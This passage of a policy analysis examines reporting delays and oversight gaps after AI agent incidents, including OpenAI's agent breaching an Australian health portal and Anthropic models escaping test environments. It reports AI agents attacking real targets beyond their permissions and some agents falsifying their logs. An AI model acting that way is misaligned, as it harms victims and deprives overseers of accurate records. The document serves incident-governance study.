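This matters for reporting deadlines, which generally start when the developer discovers an incident. If New York's 72-hour rule had covered both events, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Anthropic would have had to tell the police by 1 October, which would have shortened the 81-day wait by six days. Australia would still have waited eight weeks, and Philadelphia more than ten weeks.

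Penalties for concealment don't help when the developer hasn't found the fault. The delays therefore strengthen the case for an independent body with someone inside the company who reads logs before anyone decides whether to report. They also strengthen the case, made by some supporters of command, for requiring developers to keep tamper-resistant records and submit to audits. But an embedded evaluator could have misread the May traffic just as OpenAI's engineers did.

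Information sharing also deserves some credit, since Anthropic went looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. But that disclosure was public, so the clearest case of one developer learning from another didn't need a confidential channel. This supports the critics of secrecy more than it supports the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum may also have circulated a warning, but outsiders would have no way to know.

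The Australian government's own systems also missed the breach, and an investigation was to ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Legislators have had trouble finding out who noticed what. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Anthropic on 10 August whether anyone there or at Irregular, an outside testing firm, had seen unusual activity before 23 July in the environments that Anthropic's models had broken out of. The reply didn't address the question, and Rep. Casar's office had to ask again. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic missed a warning or ignored one.

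### Not reporting

The 29 days between OpenAI's write-up and its email are the best evidence in these cases for giving hierarchical authority the lead over information sharing. OpenAI knew that its agent had entered a government's computers and which government it was, and it had the discretion to wait. Google also used its discretion. Fischer and Presta report that its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, only after the Wall Street Journal asked it for comment.

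OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating, which a careful engineer might do without a deadline, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the company was afraid of a fine. If that explanation is right, requiring a short preliminary notice would have solved most of the problem, and a safe harbour would have added little. However, OpenAI has an interest in appearing innocent, and nobody outside the company has published evidence for or against its explanation.

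OpenAI's publication policy also needs a separate rule for notifying victims. On 16 September OpenAI published six incident reports under a new framework, but the Medicare case was not among them. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track". Delay is sensible for publication, but OpenAI should still promptly tell the organisation that has the weakness.

Anthropic took nine days to tell the police, though it had no clear legal duty to do so. Supporters of exchange can fairly say that a company reported quickly without an order. Supporters of command can answer that President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, and that Anthropic contacted the police, the State Department and the Force over the following five days. The timing looks like the shadow of hierarchy. But Anthropic had published its more serious incidents in July, before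 the Force existed, so the dates can't settle which side is right.

### Not passing on

In Australia the information mostly moved upwards, from the agency to its minister's advisers, the minister and then the prime minister. The institute that the government had set up to understand AI was told on the ninth day, after someone considered how leaving it out would look. Critics of hierarchy predict this weakness, and it supports the case for specialists talking to each other directly. A simple rule that any report about an AI agent goes to the institute on the day it arrives would have been enough, and it would take an order from above to make every agency follow it. It is less clear whether the institute would have done anything useful in those nine days.

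The emails also give some support to the worry that confidential exchange shuts out the public. On 18 September Garrett McDonald, Services Australia's chief information security officer, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. He had some reason to do so, because his team was still checking the logs. But the portal had been offline for three days, and the agreement would have let the official and the company decide between themselves when Australians could hear about the breach. Albanese announced it six days after the email, so any delay was short.

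Information Age could report this message because a senator, Fatima Payman, had asked for the documents. The legislature had the power to demand papers, so it got a far more precise account than the government's own review had made public, though not until two months after the announcement. California's legislators have no equivalent right to see an incident report under SB 53.

Incident reports were also poorly shared between countries. OpenAI told Brussels about the Hugging Face incident, but in November the AI Office was still asking how many incidents there had been. The companies had the list, and no authority seems to have had all of it. As supporters of provisional rules would point out, pooling reports would have helped most here, because a regulator can't compare developers' failures if each government knows only about the ones that involved its own websites.

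### Not acting

Services Australia took the portal offline within hours of confirming the weakness. In the most disruptive response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model involved and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to Rep. Casar's office. No public record shows a regulator ordering either step.

People who favour exchange can cite this as self-correction, but those who favour command would reply that OpenAI chose when to stop and could choose when to restart, and that its earlier repair had lasted only days. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want someone outside the company to make that decision. The incident fits all of these positions because no outsider tried and failed to stop OpenAI.

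The AI Office is a more awkward case for supporters of command. So far it has mainly asked questions. It may be following the proper order, with a decision to come in 2027. But like FINMA at Credit Suisse, it shows that an authority with strong powers won't necessarily use them quickly. The Australian police did not act because they were waiting for someone to report a crime, while the government believed that no law had been broken.

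Governments have been quicker to rewrite their rules than to apply them. Australia accepted new rules two months after learning of the breach, and California revised its proposals in about the same time. This supports the view that rules should be provisional. But both governments were reacting to a few well-publicised events, and neither had a pool of reports to work from.

### The incidents nobody has found

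All these delays come from incidents that somebody eventually discovered. If an agent entered a company's server last June and nobody has noticed, that delay is still growing and isn't included in any table. The averages are therefore too low by an unknown amount.

None of the other incidents was discovered through a mandatory report to a regulator, which is not reassuring. Hugging Face detected its own intruder. OpenAI and Anthropic found incidents by searching old transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute revealed on 4 August that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during a test, as Rep. Casar's office wrote to the company. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an outside laboratory, detected a failed attempt on the US Education Department's website by agents that were probably OpenAI's.

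Searching transcripts can also miss incidents, because agents can falsify their logs, as some of OpenAI's did in July. Searching also makes companies look worse than those that don't search. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the known cases partly because OpenAI searched billions of runs and Anthropic more than 141,000, and both published some of what they found. A developer with no published incidents may have safer models, or may not have looked. OpenAI wrote up the breach of Australia's portal nearly two months after it happened, and might never have searched for it without the Hugging Face attack.
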